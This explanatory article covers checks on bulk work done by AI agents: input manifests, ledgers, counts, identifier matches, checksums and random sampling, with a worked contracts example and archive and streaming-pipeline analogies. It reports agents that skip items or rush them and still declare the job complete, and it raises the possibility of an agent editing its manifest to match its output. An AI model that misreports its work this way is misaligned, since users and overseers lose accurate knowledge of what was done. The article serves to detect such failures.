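# Counts and input lists as checks on bulk work done by AI agents

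## How bulk work is checked against a list of its inputs

A bulk task applies the same instruction to every item in a set, such as files, records or messages. An AI agent, a language model set up with software to carry out a job in many steps by itself, can skip some of those items and still report the job complete. Data engineers have long guarded against lost items by listing the inputs beforehand, recording what happens to each one and comparing the records with the list at the end. The same checks can apply to an agent's work.

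Scott Hadfield, a senior engineer at the web consultancy Tag1, used an AI agent to audit the security of 25 add-on modules for Drupal, a system for building websites. He writes in Tag1's *How to deal with AI Agents that Phone It In* (December 2025) that the agent did solid work on the first few modules, then took shortcuts and guessed at what a module did. After 18 modules, the agent said that 6 remained and that it would batch those into one audit. Hadfield found the batched audit disappointing. The same agent was far more thorough when he gave it a single module.

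Eighteen and 6 make 24, not 25. Hadfield does not mention the discrepancy, and it may be harmless. The agent may have been partway through a nineteenth module, or Hadfield may have given the figures loosely. The announcement doesn't include enough detail to tell, or to identify the missing module if one was dropped.

Hadfield had set up two agents on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. One took the location of a module, audited its code and wrote a report. The other searched the site's two module folders, contributed and custom, and ran the audit agent on whatever it found. He first suspected that Anthropic was throttling heavy use by flat-rate subscribers, but dropped that idea for an explanation he calls "planner fatigue". He thought the searching agent gave up depth to finish because it had to both get through the folders and have each module audited, and had not been told that the audits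 mattered more. He based this explanation on what he saw, not on an experiment.

Anthropic's staff describe much the same behaviour and explain it differently. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) calls it "agentic laziness" and gives the example of an agent that addresses 35 of the 50 items in a security review and declares the job done. The post blames long work in a single context window, the limited stretch of text that a model can take into account at one time. (It also introduces a product feature that gives separate agents their own windows, so the diagnosis suits the vendor.)

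Hadfield's remedy was to replace the searching agent with a short script that loops over the modules and calls the audit agent once for each. This both removes the competing goal and gives every audit a fresh context window, so an improvement would not show which of the two explanations is right. The script loops over only the contributed modules, although the searching agent had covered the custom ones too. It also doesn't compare the reports with the modules at the end, so if the audit agent failed on one module and wrote nothing, Hadfield would have to notice the missing report himself.

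### Why a final report does not show which items the agent handled

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, and it keeps no memory between calls. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) defines the harness as the layer that calls the model, handles its requests to use tools and decides when to stop. The model and harness together make up the agent. Hugging Face acknowledges that the terms are unsettled, and some writers use a separate word, "scaffold", for the instructions and tool descriptions. For bulk work, it is more useful to define the harness broadly, as the software around the model that runs its tools, stores its state and decides when it continues or stops.

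At each step the model works from whatever the harness has put into the context window. When the window fills up on a long job, the harness may replace earlier steps with a summary. Each summary loses detail, as Anthropic concedes, so an agent near the end of the job may be writing its report from a condensed version of its early work. This loss can't be the only reason agents miss files, though. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents sets of files small enough to fit in the window, and most of the reviews still missed some.

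Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript, the complete record of what the agent wrote and did in a run, from the outcome, the state of the world afterwards. The agent's final report is part of the transcript. The agent may write "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. A bulk task has an outcome for each item, and a fluent paragraph on the security of 25 modules can read the same whether the agent carefully audited all 25 or only 18.

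Many harnesses still rely on the model to report whether work remains. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) cites thirteen agent frameworks in which a signal from the model helps to decide whether work continues. A harness can instead use its own stopping rule, but someone has to write one for each task. In the paper's tests, models labelled the stage they had reached in simulated customer-service jobs. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 chose the right label 87 to 89 per cent of the time once a job was complete, but only 6 to 12 per cent of the time in the middle of one. GPT-6 Astra had the opposite weakness. After a formatting quirk was removed from its replies, it was right at every mid-task check but at only 48 per cent of the checks on finished jobs, where its wrong labels named an earlier stage. A newer model may therefore err towards caution, which is less harmful to someone waiting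 on 25 audits, but its signal is still a poor guide to whether work remains.

Stopping early is common too. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that pursue patients' cases over many steps, 1,053 runs ended incomplete. In 744 of them the agent itself stopped with required work unfinished, and only 219 reached the limit on actions. Nearly all the agents that stopped early had done some of the work, which makes the gap harder to spot because there are real results to show. Neither study used a long list of similar items, so the percentages do not carry over to bulk tasks.

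### From the input manifest to the exception list

The method starts with an input manifest, a list of every item the task must cover, each with a stable identifier. Someone fixes this list before the work starts, because a list that the agent compiles afterwards from its own reports will match those reports even if the agent skipped items. For Hadfield's audit, the manifest would be a file of 25 folder paths. A path is a better identifier than a position, since "the nineteenth module" can refer to a different module once somebody installs another one.

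The ledger is a stored record of what has happened to each item so far. Here it might hold one row per module, with a status (waiting, audited, failed) and the location of the report. It is kept in a file or database outside the context window, so summarizing the conversation does not erase it. If the agent fills in the rows, they may still be wrong, because "audited" is then only the agent's claim that it audited the module.

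The output is whatever the task was supposed to produce, in this case 25 reports. Reconciliation means comparing the manifest, ledger and output and accounting for every difference. All three are needed because different comparisons expose different faults. If a module is in the manifest but has no row in the ledger, nobody attempted it. If the ledger marks a module as audited but the module has no report, the record does not match the work.

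The remaining items go onto an exception list, which records whether each one failed, was excluded or is still unexplained, and gives a reason. If the agent audits 23 of 25 modules and lists the other two, one because its code would not open and one because the site no longer uses it, the user knows the status of all 25. An unqualified "all done" gives the user less information, even when it is true.

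A count check compares the number of items expected with the number reported or produced. It takes little work and would have flagged the 18 and 6 at once, but it doesn't show which module is missing. It also misses the error if one module is skipped and another is audited twice, because the total is still 25. An identifier match compares the two lists item by item and shows which items are missing, duplicated or unexpected. A checksum is a short value computed from content and used to detect changes to it. With a checksum for each module in the manifest, Hadfield could tell whether a module's code had changed between the listing and the audit, but not whether the agent had read the code.

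Data engineers routinely combine these checks. Soda, a commercial tool, can compare both aggregate figures and individual records, according to its documentation, *Reconciliation checks*. In an engineering post, Meta (2026) describes replacing the system that copies its social-network data into a warehouse for analysis. Meta ran the old and new versions side by side for tens of thousands of jobs. Software compared the row count and checksum of each pair of tables and logged every mismatch. Once an hour, another program searched only the mismatched tables for example rows that caused the mismatch, so that engineers could trace the fault.

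Meta compared the new system's output with the old system's, though, rather than with a list of inputs. A match showed that the new system reproduced the old one, including any errors the old one made.

### Three questions that need different evidence

Checking bulk work involves three questions: whether the manifest contains every item the task should cover, whether the agent processed every item on the manifest, and whether each result is right. People tend to ask them all at once as "is it done?", and they can easily mistake a good answer to one for an answer to the others.

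Hadfield's script shows how a check can succeed even when the manifest is incomplete. If someone listed only the contributed modules, the reports could match the list exactly even though no custom module had been audited. Finding modules missing from the list requires an independent source, such as the site's own record of installed modules. His original arrangement had a related weakness, because the agent that searched for modules also oversaw the audits, so any module it missed would also have been missing from its count.

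Count checks and identifier matches test whether the agent processed every listed item, provided that someone has defined "processed". It could mean opening a file, reading all of it or writing a report on it. Coverage is the share of the required items, or of their content, that the agent processed. These two shares can differ widely. For example, an agent that reads only the first ten lines of every file has covered all of the files but very little of the text.

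Neither check detects a processed-but-wrong item, one that the agent handled and counted but whose result is incorrect. If Hadfield's agent had split its batched audit into separate short reports, one for each remaining module, they would all have passed an identifier match. To find a vulnerability that the agent overlooked, a reviewer would have to go back to the code, or at least to a sample of it.

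Government auditors have used a similar division for decades. The US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual* (GAO, 2026) sets three objectives for information processing: completeness, accuracy and validity. These match the three questions closely but not exactly. The Department of Defense's *FISCAM Control Objectives and Techniques* (2011), which uses an earlier wording, defines completeness to mean that every transaction enters the system, is "processed once and only once" and appears in the output. Completeness therefore covers both the manifest and the processing. Accuracy corresponds to the correctness of each result. Validity means that the recorded transactions really took place, which for an agent would mean that every report corresponds to a real module.

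Auditors can reasonably put the list and its processing under one heading when paper forms or sales create the list of transactions and the computer only receives it. An agent often has to make the list itself. If it is asked to "audit all our modules", it must find out which modules "all" covers, and it can leave a module off the list or list a module and then fail to audit it.

### Who can compare, and where the method comes from

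The agent can check its output against the manifest before it reports. The harness can run the same check in ordinary code, for instance when the model signals that it has finished. The user can also do it afterwards by comparing the folder of modules with the folder of reports side by side. GAO similarly distinguishes user controls, which people perform, from application controls, which programmers build into the software.

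The practice is much older than agents. USDOJ OIG's *Select Application Controls Review of the Federal Bureau of Prisons's Sentry Database* (2003), an audit by the US Justice Department's inspector general, reproduces guidance from an earlier edition of the same manual, parts of which date from when paper forms were handled in batches. Each batch had a control sheet showing the number of documents and the total of some key field. The computer calculated the same two figures while clerks entered the data. If the figures disagreed, the batch was "out of balance" and went no further until someone had found the cause. The guidance lists three possible causes: missing data, a wrongly entered amount, or a mistake in the control sheet itself. When an agent's output doesn't match a manifest, it is easy to forget that the manifest may be wrong.

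The same guidance describes an identifier match without using the term. A payroll system compares time sheets with the master file of employees and reports sheets that match no employee, employees with no sheet and employees with two. According to the guidance, checking every transaction by eye also works, but it takes so long that organisations normally keep it for small numbers of high-value items.

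Conventional programs lose records when something breaks, for example when a file fails to arrive or a job crashes halfway. An agent may also handle the first record carefully and the twentieth carelessly, or lump the last six together, and these controls do not account for that. Counts and identifier matches should therefore work well for finding items that an agent skipped, and less well for finding items that it rushed.

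Evidence on agents is recent and thin. All but one of the works that Smyth and colleagues review on agents misreporting their own work date from 2026, and several are the vendors' own documents. Much of the other evidence comes from practitioners describing a single job, as Hadfield does. There is also better evidence on how often agents leave work undone than on how much a manifest would help. *BABA-Bench* hints that a manifest could help, since supplying a verified route through each case raised the share of runs in which Gemini 3.7 Flash met the strict standard from 29.8 to 91.5 per cent. A bare manifest may well achieve less, because a route probably gives an agent more information than a list of items does.

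## A worked example: 240 contracts and the errors each check finds

In this invented example, a company keeps 240 supplier contracts in files numbered 1 to 240 and asks an AI agent to find the renewal date in each one. The agent returns a table with two columns, contract number and renewal date, and reports that it has processed all 240. Real contracts rarely have such tidy names, but whole numbers keep the arithmetic simple. Because the example is invented, we can also choose the agent's errors and see which checks find them.

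The input manifest is the set M = {1, 2, …, 240}, which contains each contract number exactly once. The output is a list O, with one row for each result the agent returned. O has to be a list so that a contract number can appear twice, because repeated work is one of the faults to look for. If the company's software merged rows with the same number on import, the checks would miss these duplicates.

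### Omissions and duplicates that cancel out

A count check tests only whether O has as many rows as M has members. If the agent skips contract 17 and makes no other mistake, O has 239 rows and the check fails. An accounting textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong calls a count of documents the minimum needed to control completeness, but warns that somebody could deliberately replace one document with another without changing the count. An agent can do the same by accident. If it skips contract 17 and processes contract 18 twice, O has 240 rows and the check passes.

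Adding up the contract numbers catches that error. The numbers from 1 to 240 add up to 28,920, but with 17 missing and 18 repeated, the total is 28,921. One omission and one duplicate always change the total, because two different contracts have different numbers. Accountants call a sum that is useful only as a check, such as a total of customer numbers, a hash total. GAO uses the broader term "control total" for the sum of any numerical field. If the only fault is a single missing contract, the shortfall equals its number, so 239 rows that fall short by 17 must lack contract 17. If two contracts are missing, a shortfall of 40 could come from any of 19 pairs.

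If the agent skips contracts 17 and 23 and processes 18 and 22 twice, O still has 240 rows. The skipped numbers and the repeated numbers each add up to 40, so the sum of the contract numbers is still 28,920. Both checks pass, although the company has no renewal date for two of its contracts.

ACT Wiki's *Hash total*, a reference page for corporate treasurers, claims only that the method can detect "many - but not all" errors. The page lists omissions and duplicated entries among the errors a hash total can detect, but here they occur together and the total reveals neither. The Hong Kong textbook overstates the check when it says that matching batch totals ensure that all documents were entered, and correctly.

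How much this matters depends on how the errors arise. If the two skipped contracts and the two repeated ones were chosen at random, the sums of their numbers would match in only about one case in 358. But an agent's slips are probably not random. It would produce exactly this error by opening file 18 instead of 17 and file 22 instead of 23. Any two slips of the same distance in opposite directions cancel in the same way.

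Checking the sum of the squares as well would help a little. It would expose this fault, because the squares of 17 and 23 add up to 818 and those of 18 and 22 add up to 808. But it would miss an agent that skipped contracts 1, 5 and 6 and repeated 2, 3 and 7, because the two sets have the same sum and the same sum of squares. Once the company has both lists, comparing them directly is easier.

### What the identifier match reports

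The identifier match counts the rows of O for each number in M. Here it finds no rows for 17 and 23, and two rows each for 18 and 22.

The textbook calls the same procedure a "batch sequence check" when it is used on documents with serial numbers. The computer sorts the entries, compares them with the expected range and reports missing, duplicate and out-of-range numbers. This works best when the organisation controls the numbering. The textbook's counterexample is customer orders numbered by the customers. Supplier contracts have the same problem if each supplier uses its own reference, so a real company would have to assign numbers itself or list the file paths.

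A shortcut is to count the distinct numbers in O. Here there are only 238, which shows that something is wrong but not which contracts are missing. The shortcut would miss the error entirely if the agent skipped 17 and 23 and labeled two stray rows 241 and 242, because O would then have the expected 240 distinct numbers. The identifier match would list 17 and 23 as missing and 241 and 242 as unexpected.

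To fix this, the agent processes contracts 17 and 23, and someone removes the surplus rows for 18 and 22. The duplicates are worth comparing before they are deleted, because they give some evidence of how accurate the other rows are. If the two rows for contract 18 give different dates, at least one is wrong. If the dates match, that is only weak reassurance, because the agent may have made the same mistake twice.

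### Errors that pass the identifier match

After the repair, O has exactly one row for each contract. Suppose that it still contains these errors:

- Contract 31 renews on 1 March 2027 and contract 32 on 1 September 2027, but the agent has put each date in the other's row.
- The agent read contract 58 only to page three and copied the date it found there. An amendment on page nine moves the renewal back by a year.
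- The row for contract 104 contains the words "date to be confirmed", although the contract gives a date.
- Contract 175 comes from an American supplier and gives the date as 04/03/2027, meaning 3 April. The agent recorded 4 March.

The count, the identifier total and the identifier match all pass, because none of them uses the date column.

A total of the dates would not help either. The total on a batch's control sheet works because someone can add up the amounts before clerks enter them. Nobody can add up the renewal dates first, because finding them is the task. Even if the company had the correct total, the swap between contracts 31 and 32 would leave it unchanged.

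One simple check does find the placeholder. GAO's manual describes rules that test whether each entry has the right form, including its length, characters and range. In its example, a field that accepts numbers from 1 to 100 rejects "387" and "abc". A rule that every renewal date must be a real date within the next ten years would reject "date to be confirmed" without anyone opening a contract. Under the manual, rejected entries stay in a separate store and are listed on an error report until someone resolves them, much like an exception list. The rule would not catch an agent that fills every gap with 1 January 2027, and the repeated date might not look suspicious, because many contracts do renew on 1 January.

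On contract 58, the agent made a coverage error as well as returning a wrong result, because it left most of the contract unread. If the harness records which pages the agent opened, that record could show that it stopped at page three. If the contract had not been amended, the date on page three would have been right, and no check of the result could have revealed the unread pages.

### What a checksum can and cannot prove

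Suppose the company computes a checksum for each contract when it draws up the manifest, and another when the agent finishes. If the two values for a contract differ, someone changed the file during the job, perhaps by saving a signed version over a draft. The agent may have taken its date from either version, so the company would have to process that contract again.

As with Hadfield's modules, matching checksums do not show that the agent read anything. But input checksums can reveal duplicate files. If files 17 and 18 have the same checksum, someone has probably saved one document under both numbers, and the real contract 17 may be missing from the folder. The identifier match would not find this, since both numbers are in M and both have a row in O.

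If the harness computes a checksum of the output when the agent saves the table, the user can later use it to confirm only that nobody has edited the table and that no rows were lost in transfer. The checksum won't expose the wrong date for contract 175, because the saved table already contained that date. Testing correctness this way would require the checksum of a correct table, which the company does not have. Meta could use checksums to compare its two data systems because the old system had already produced the tables it needed for comparison.

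The company could run the agent twice and compare the checksums of the two outputs. The checksums would differ if one run wrote "1 March 2027" and the other wrote "2027-03-01" for the same date. Matching checksums wouldn't rule out errors, because both runs could make the same mistakes in the same format.

The terms are also easy to confuse. Nacha's *ACH File Overview*, which describes the format of American bank-payment files, uses "checksum" for a hash total. The hash total stayed the same when 18 and 22 replaced 17 and 23, because the errors offset each other, but a proper checksum of the sorted contract numbers would almost certainly have changed. Anyone who relies on a "matching checksum" therefore needs to know which kind it is.

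### Sampling for wrong results

Rereading all 240 contracts to find the other wrong dates would mean doing the job again, so the usual compromise is to reread a random sample. The chance that the sample contains at least one wrong result is

P = 1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

where N is the number of results, d the number that are wrong and n the size of the sample. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The lower term, C(N, n), counts every possible sample, and the upper term counts the samples that contain only correct results. Their ratio is therefore the chance of drawing a sample with no wrong result. PNNL's *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling (Discover Unacceptable Grid Cells)*, from an American national laboratory, uses the formula to plan searches for contamination in buildings and notes that it applies to any finite population of items.

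Suppose 12 of the 240 dates are wrong, or 5 per cent, and a reviewer rereads 30 contracts. The formula gives 1 − C(228, 30) / C(240, 30). Both numbers are enormous, but their ratio reduces to a product of twelve fractions, one for each wrong date:

210/240 × 209/239 × … × 199/229 ≈ 0.19

The contract with the first wrong date is outside the sample with probability 210/240, because 210 of the 240 contracts were not sampled. If it is outside, so are 209 of the remaining 239 contracts, which gives the second fraction, and so on. All twelve are outside the sample with probability 0.19, so the reviewer finds at least one wrong date with probability 0.81.

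*Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020), written for the US food inspection service (FSIS), uses the simpler formula 1 − (1 − v)^n, where v is the proportion of violations. With v = 0.05 and a sample of n = 30, it gives 0.79. This is slightly low for the contracts because the formula allows the same contract to be drawn more than once, which a reviewer never does.

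A probability of 0.81 means that about one sample in five would contain no error, even though 12 dates are wrong. *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification* (Wendelberger, 2015) gives tables for checking stocks of nuclear material at Los Alamos. For a population of 240, a 95 per cent chance of finding a defect requires a sample of 27 items if 10 per cent are defective, 52 if 5 per cent are, and 81 if 3 per cent are. If only one date is wrong, the chance of finding it equals the share of the contracts sampled. That is 12.5 per cent for a sample of 30, and the reviewer would have to read 228 contracts to reach 95 per cent.

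Larger jobs need few extra items in the sample. Wendelberger gives a sample size of 59 for detecting a 5 per cent defect rate with the same confidence, whether the population is 15,000 or ten million. The 240 contracts require a sample of 52, which is more than a fifth of the total. Sampling therefore takes a larger share of the work in small bulk tasks than in large ones.

A sample of 30 contracts contains 1.5 of the 12 wrong dates on average, so correcting only the dates found there would usually leave ten or eleven wrong. The reviewer also has to ask how the error arose. If the agent misread an American date, checking every American supplier's contract would probably find more errors than checking a second random sample.

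### What a clean sample permits one to conclude

Suppose the reviewer reads 30 contracts and finds no errors. A few of the 240 dates could still be wrong, because a sample of 30 is quite likely to miss them. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, address the same problem in small medical trials where no patient has a particular side effect. They set the upper limit on the true rate at 1 − α^(1/n), where α is 0.05 for 95 per cent confidence. For n = 30 this is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5 per cent. The rule of three, a common shortcut, uses 3/n and gives 10 per cent.

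These formulas assume a very large population. For exactly 240 contracts, the sampling formula gives a slightly lower limit. If 21 dates were wrong, 5.3 per cent of samples of 30 would be clean, and if 22 were wrong, 4.6 per cent would be. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, the clean sample therefore rules out 22 or more wrong dates, so the upper limit is 21, or 8.75 per cent of the total. This is not an estimate of how many dates are wrong. A company that would lose money on every missed renewal may still find the check inadequate, because as many as 21 dates could be wrong.

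The calculation also depends on how the reviewer works. PNNL explicitly assumes that every sampled item is classified correctly. If the reviewer recognises only seven wrong dates in ten, the chance of finding at least one of the 12 falls from 0.81 to about 0.67. A reviewer who stops at page three, as the agent did, would approve the wrong date for contract 58. GAO tells auditors to define in advance what counts as a deviation. Here, the company would have to decide whether "renewal date" means the day the new term begins or the last day on which it can cancel.

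The sample must also be random, so that every set of 30 contracts has the same chance of selection. The first 30 would be a poor choice, because an agent may work carefully at the start and rush later, as Hadfield's did. GAO also accepts choosing a random starting point and then selecting at a fixed interval. Here, a reviewer could start at a random number from 1 to 8 and take every eighth contract, which would spread the sample across the whole job.

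The reviewer should draw the sample from M, because a sample drawn from O cannot include a contract that the agent omitted. Even a sample of 30 from M has a 23 per cent chance of including contract 17 or 23, so sampling is a poor substitute for the identifier match.

### What each check costs

If a person needs ten minutes to find and confirm the renewal date in a contract, checking a sample of 30 takes five hours, a sample of 52 takes nearly nine hours, and all 240 take 40 hours. The company could reread all of its largest contracts and sample the rest. Software can compare the identifiers in a fraction of a second once the manifest exists, so there is little reason to check only a count or a total.

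The table assumes that the company computed checksums for the contracts when it listed them and for the results when the agent saved them. The last column gives the chance that a random sample of 30, drawn from M and reviewed without mistakes, exposes the error.

| Error | Count check | Identifier total | Identifier match | Checksum | Sample of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract 17 missing | Yes | Yes | Yes, names 17 | No | 12.5% |
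| 17 missing, 18 processed twice | No | Yes | Yes, names both | No | 12.5% for the missing contract |
| 17 and 23 missing, 18 and 22 processed twice | No | No | Yes, names all four | No | 23% for the missing contracts |
| Dates swapped between two contracts | No | No | No | No | 23% |
| Placeholder text in one row | No | No | No | No | 12.5% (a format rule finds it every time) |
| One wrong date, including one from a partly read contract | No | No | No | No | 12.5% |
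| Twelve wrong dates | No | No | No | No | 81% |
| One contract file changed after listing | No | No | No | Yes | 12.5% at most |
| Results table altered after saving | Only if the number of rows changes | Only if the sum of contract numbers changes | Only if contract numbers change | Yes | Depends on the change |
| **Cost** | One comparison | One addition per row, and numeric identifiers | A manifest and a short script | Reading every file in full, before and after | About five hours of a person's time |

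## How archives and message pipelines detect lost items

A library that sends files to another library can use the BagIt format to combine a count check, an identifier match and checksums in a single package. The Library of Congress and the California Digital Library developed the format, and according to Dublin Core's *BagIt File Packaging Format*, libraries and archives have widely adopted it for transfers. A bag is an ordinary folder. Its "data" subfolder holds the files being sent, called the payload, and a few small text files beside that subfolder describe the payload.

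### What "complete" and "valid" mean in BagIt

*The BagIt File Packaging Format (V1.0)* (Kunze, Littman and colleagues, 2018) requires every bag to have at least one payload manifest. This is a text file that must list every payload file exactly once, one per line, with its checksum and path. It serves as an input manifest, with the path as the identifier.

The sender can also include a line called Payload-Oxum, which holds the total number of bytes in the payload and, after a full stop, the number of files. In the standard's example, 279164409832.1198 means about 279 gigabytes in 1,198 files. A computer can look up file sizes almost instantly, whereas computing checksums requires reading all 279 gigabytes. Kunze and colleagues therefore offer Payload-Oxum as a quick way to spot an incomplete bag, but software must still verify every checksum before the bag counts as valid.

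A bag is complete if it has all its required parts, every file listed in the manifest is present, and every payload file present is listed in the manifest. It is valid if it is complete and every checksum matches. Checking completeness mainly means matching identifiers in both directions, while checking validity also tests the content.

Suppose a library sends two scanned pages, each with a text file that character-recognition software produced from the image. The files are page1.tif (50,000 bytes), page1.txt (2,000), page2.tif (48,000) and page2.txt (1,900), so the Payload-Oxum line reads 101900.4. The table gives the results if the payload changes after the library writes the manifest.

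| Change to the payload | Payload-Oxum test | Complete? | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| page2.txt is missing | Fails (100000.3) | No: page2.txt missing | No |
| "1871" becomes "1817" in page1.txt | Passes (101900.4) | Yes | No: page1.txt altered |
| page1.txt gains a 40-byte line | Fails (101940.4) | Yes | No: page1.txt altered |
| Somebody adds notes.txt, 300 bytes long | Fails (102200.5) | No: notes.txt not listed | No |
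| page2.txt is missing and a stray file of 1,900 bytes is present | Passes (101900.4) | No: one missing, one not listed | No |

The quick test misses the changed year because the file stays the same length, and it misses the stray file because the two errors offset each other. It does report a failure when page1.txt gains a line, even though that bag is still complete as the standard defines it. A failed Payload-Oxum test therefore shows that something is wrong, but not what kind of fault it is.

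All four checksums on the manifest still match after notes.txt is added. Software that checked only the files on the manifest would approve the bag, so it also has to look through the folder for unlisted files. Likewise, a script that checks an agent's output has to look for rows that aren't on the input list, such as 241 and 242 in the contracts example.

As with Hadfield's script, the files can match the manifest perfectly even when the manifest is incomplete. If the library never scanned page 2, the bag could still be both complete and valid. The manifest can also change after the sender writes it. An optional second manifest holds checksums of the first, which helps detect accidental damage, but someone who can edit every file in the bag can recompute every checksum. Kunze and colleagues say the format does not protect against deliberate attacks and suggest digital signatures for that.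 An agent that can edit its own manifest poses a milder version of this problem, since it might "correct" the list to match its output. The simplest precaution is to keep the manifest where the agent cannot edit it.

A sender can deliberately leave payload files out of a bag and list them in fetch.txt, with a web address for each, for the receiver to download. The manifest must still include these files, so the bag is incomplete until they arrive. Until then, they are like the items marked "waiting" in an agent's ledger.

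### How Chaperone counts a stream that never ends

The sender of a bag can list its files because the collection is finished. Uber's services produce messages about trips, orders and drivers around the clock, so nobody can write a manifest of them in advance. The messages travel through Apache Kafka, an open-source system that stores streams of messages, called topics, for other programs to read. Uber's *Introducing Chaperone* (2016) describes the audit system the company built to detect messages lost on the way. It was then handling about a trillion messages a day.

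Each message passes through up to four stages. A program gives it to a proxy client, which sends it to a proxy server, and the server forwards it to a regional Kafka cluster (a group of servers in one data centre). For some topics, a program called uReplicator then copies the messages from the regional clusters into an aggregate cluster. For speed, the proxies collect messages in memory and forward them in batches. The proxy server acknowledges each message once it is in memory, before forwarding it. If the server crashed between those two steps, the message could be lost after the sender had received confirmation.

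Chaperone counts each topic's messages at every stage in ten-minute windows. Suppose the first three stages each count 1,000 messages for the window from 10:00 to 10:10, and the aggregate cluster counts 990. Ten messages are missing or late between the regional and aggregate clusters. Uber shows a real case in which the counts fell at the proxy and then stayed level, so engineers knew where to look. The first stage's count serves as the manifest, so if a program never hands a message to the proxy client, no stage counts it and the totals still agree.

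#### Late messages

Chaperone assigns each message to a window using the time recorded inside the message. A message from 10:09 that reaches the aggregate cluster at 10:14 still counts towards the 10:00 window. If each stage used the time of arrival instead, the message would fall into different windows at different stages and make both windows look wrong.

But until the late message arrives, the 10:00 window is one short, as it would be if the message were lost. Chaperone also measures how long messages take to reach each stage, which helps engineers recognise a delay. Teams can set alert rules and loss thresholds based on how much the data matters.

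Uber did not manage to apply the rule everywhere. Many of its messages use JSON, a text format, and searching each one for its timestamp would have taken the proxies too long, so they used the processing time instead. A message created a second before 10:10 and processed a second after it could therefore be counted in one window at the proxy and another at the clusters. Uber acknowledges that this can cause false alarms about lost data.

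#### Duplicated messages

If the pipeline delivers a message twice, the later stage has a higher count than the earlier one. As with the contracts, one lost message and one duplicate in the same window would cancel out. An audit record design published on the Apache Kafka wiki would catch this by adding a hash summary, which is a checksum of all the messages a stage has handled. If two stages had equal counts but different messages, their summaries would almost certainly differ.

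Chaperone must also avoid counting a message twice, or it would report duplicates that do not exist. The service that reads from the clusters first saves each set of counts to a log, along with a unique identifier and its position in the stream. It then sends the counts and marks the entry as done once Kafka confirms receipt. After a crash, it resends any unmarked entries and continues from the last saved position. Some counts may arrive twice, but the program that collects them discards any set whose identifier it has already received. The proxies have no such log, because it would slow them down. They save their counts when they shut down normally, so a sudden crash may lose some.

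### Why the audit should run outside the pipeline

Before Chaperone, Uber usually learned of lost data when the data's users complained. Chaperone's best result in the post was exposing a bug in uReplicator, which went into an endless loop when the Kafka servers returned unexpected errors. Chaperone raised an alert because the counts no longer agreed, while uReplicator and the servers raised none. A program's own alerts cover failures its developers anticipated, but comparing counts can also reveal losses from causes nobody anticipated.

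However, Chaperone is only partly separate from the pipeline. Some of its counting code runs inside the proxies, its counts travel over Kafka, and the service that reads from the clusters uses a component of uReplicator. A serious Kafka failure could stop the audit along with the messages.

Touffet and Olivier's *How we measure data completeness at scale* describes how Datadog, a company that monitors other firms' computer systems, detects lost data. Its system gives every payload (such as a log entry or a measurement) a unique identifier and records when the payload enters and leaves each segment of the pipeline. If ten payloads enter a segment and nine leave, the segment is 90 per cent complete. Repeated reports about the same payload change nothing, because the system already holds its status. Datadog groups payloads by when it first received them, on its own clock, because customers may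 send data very late.

Datadog built this system without Kafka, and it kept running through a major Kafka failure. It still relies on a small library inside each service it measures. It also tracks only a sample of payloads individually and weights each one to represent the rest, so its percentages are estimates. Sampling is reasonable for billions of payloads a second, but there is no reason to sample the identifiers of a few hundred files.

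An Apache Kafka proposal gives a more practical reason for a separate checker: audit code inside users' programs leaves gaps, because those programs use many languages and versions and nobody can make every team upgrade. Telling each agent to keep its own count has a similar weakness, since the check happens only where an agent follows the instruction.

Uber published Chaperone's code but archived the repository on 18 February 2021, and its page now lists the project as deprecated and unmaintained (Uber, *Chaperone*). *Real-time Data Infrastructure at Uber* (Fu and Soman, 2021), presented at a conference that June, still described Chaperone in the present tense. Uber may have kept an internal version after abandoning the public one, but it is unclear whether the company still uses Chaperone.

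Fu and Soman write that Chaperone counts "unique messages", while the 2016 post refers to a total count. If the newer description is exact, a duplicate can no longer offset a lost message in the count. Engineers would still need to compare the messages themselves to identify the lost one, and the 2016 post describes extracting messages from a suspect window to do this.

Some messages arrive but fail in the program that should process them. Fu and Soman describe a "dead letter queue" for these. After several failed attempts, the software moves the message to a separate topic, where users can later retry or delete it. This keeps one bad message from blocking the rest, and the queue serves as an exception list.

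### What carries over to agents

Matching by identifier works only if each identifier stays the same from one stage to the next, and the file names in a bag can easily change. A computer can store the "ú" in "Núñez" as one character or as a "u" followed by an accent, and some systems convert one form to the other. The software may then report a file as missing even though it is in the folder. Kunze and colleagues recommend converting both lists to the same form before comparing them. A language model can cause worse mismatches by dropping the accent or shortening the name when it writes its results. The harness can avoid this by copying the identifier from the manifest into each result instead of relying on the model to write it.

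Counting at each hand-over also suits work done by agents. Suppose the harness divides the 240 contracts among eight agents, and a ninth merges their tables. If the eight tables contain 240 rows and the merged table contains 233, the merging agent lost seven rows, and the other eight agents don't need to run again. Since the harness has a finite list, it can match identifiers at every hand-over and identify the seven missing contracts, which Chaperone's counts could not do. Small losses add up over several stages. In Datadog's example, one service passes on 98 per cent of its payloads and the next passes on 96 per cent of those, which leaves 94 per cent.

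Counting works only while the items stay separate. If the ninth agent writes a two-page summary of all 240 contracts, the output has no rows to count. The harness could have the agent list the contracts it drew on, but that list would only be the agent's claim. Software can record that a message arrived at a Kafka cluster or that an agent opened a contract, but not that the agent took the contract's contents into account.

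As at Uber, a checker separate from the worker is useful because it doesn't depend on the worker's reports. Code that counts the rows in the agents' tables checks the output directly, just as a library that receives a bag recomputes the checksums instead of trusting the sender. Such a count detects only missing or surplus items. Even for ordinary data, Uber built a separate platform to detect quality problems, and it covers more than 2,000 critical datasets.

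### Why generated text has no checksum to match

A copied file should have the same checksum as the original, so BagIt can check a photograph and a spreadsheet in the same way, as strings of bytes. The table of renewal dates has no original to supply a correct checksum. Similarly, an agent that summarises a contract is supposed to produce something different from the contract, so the contract's checksum can't be used to check the summary.

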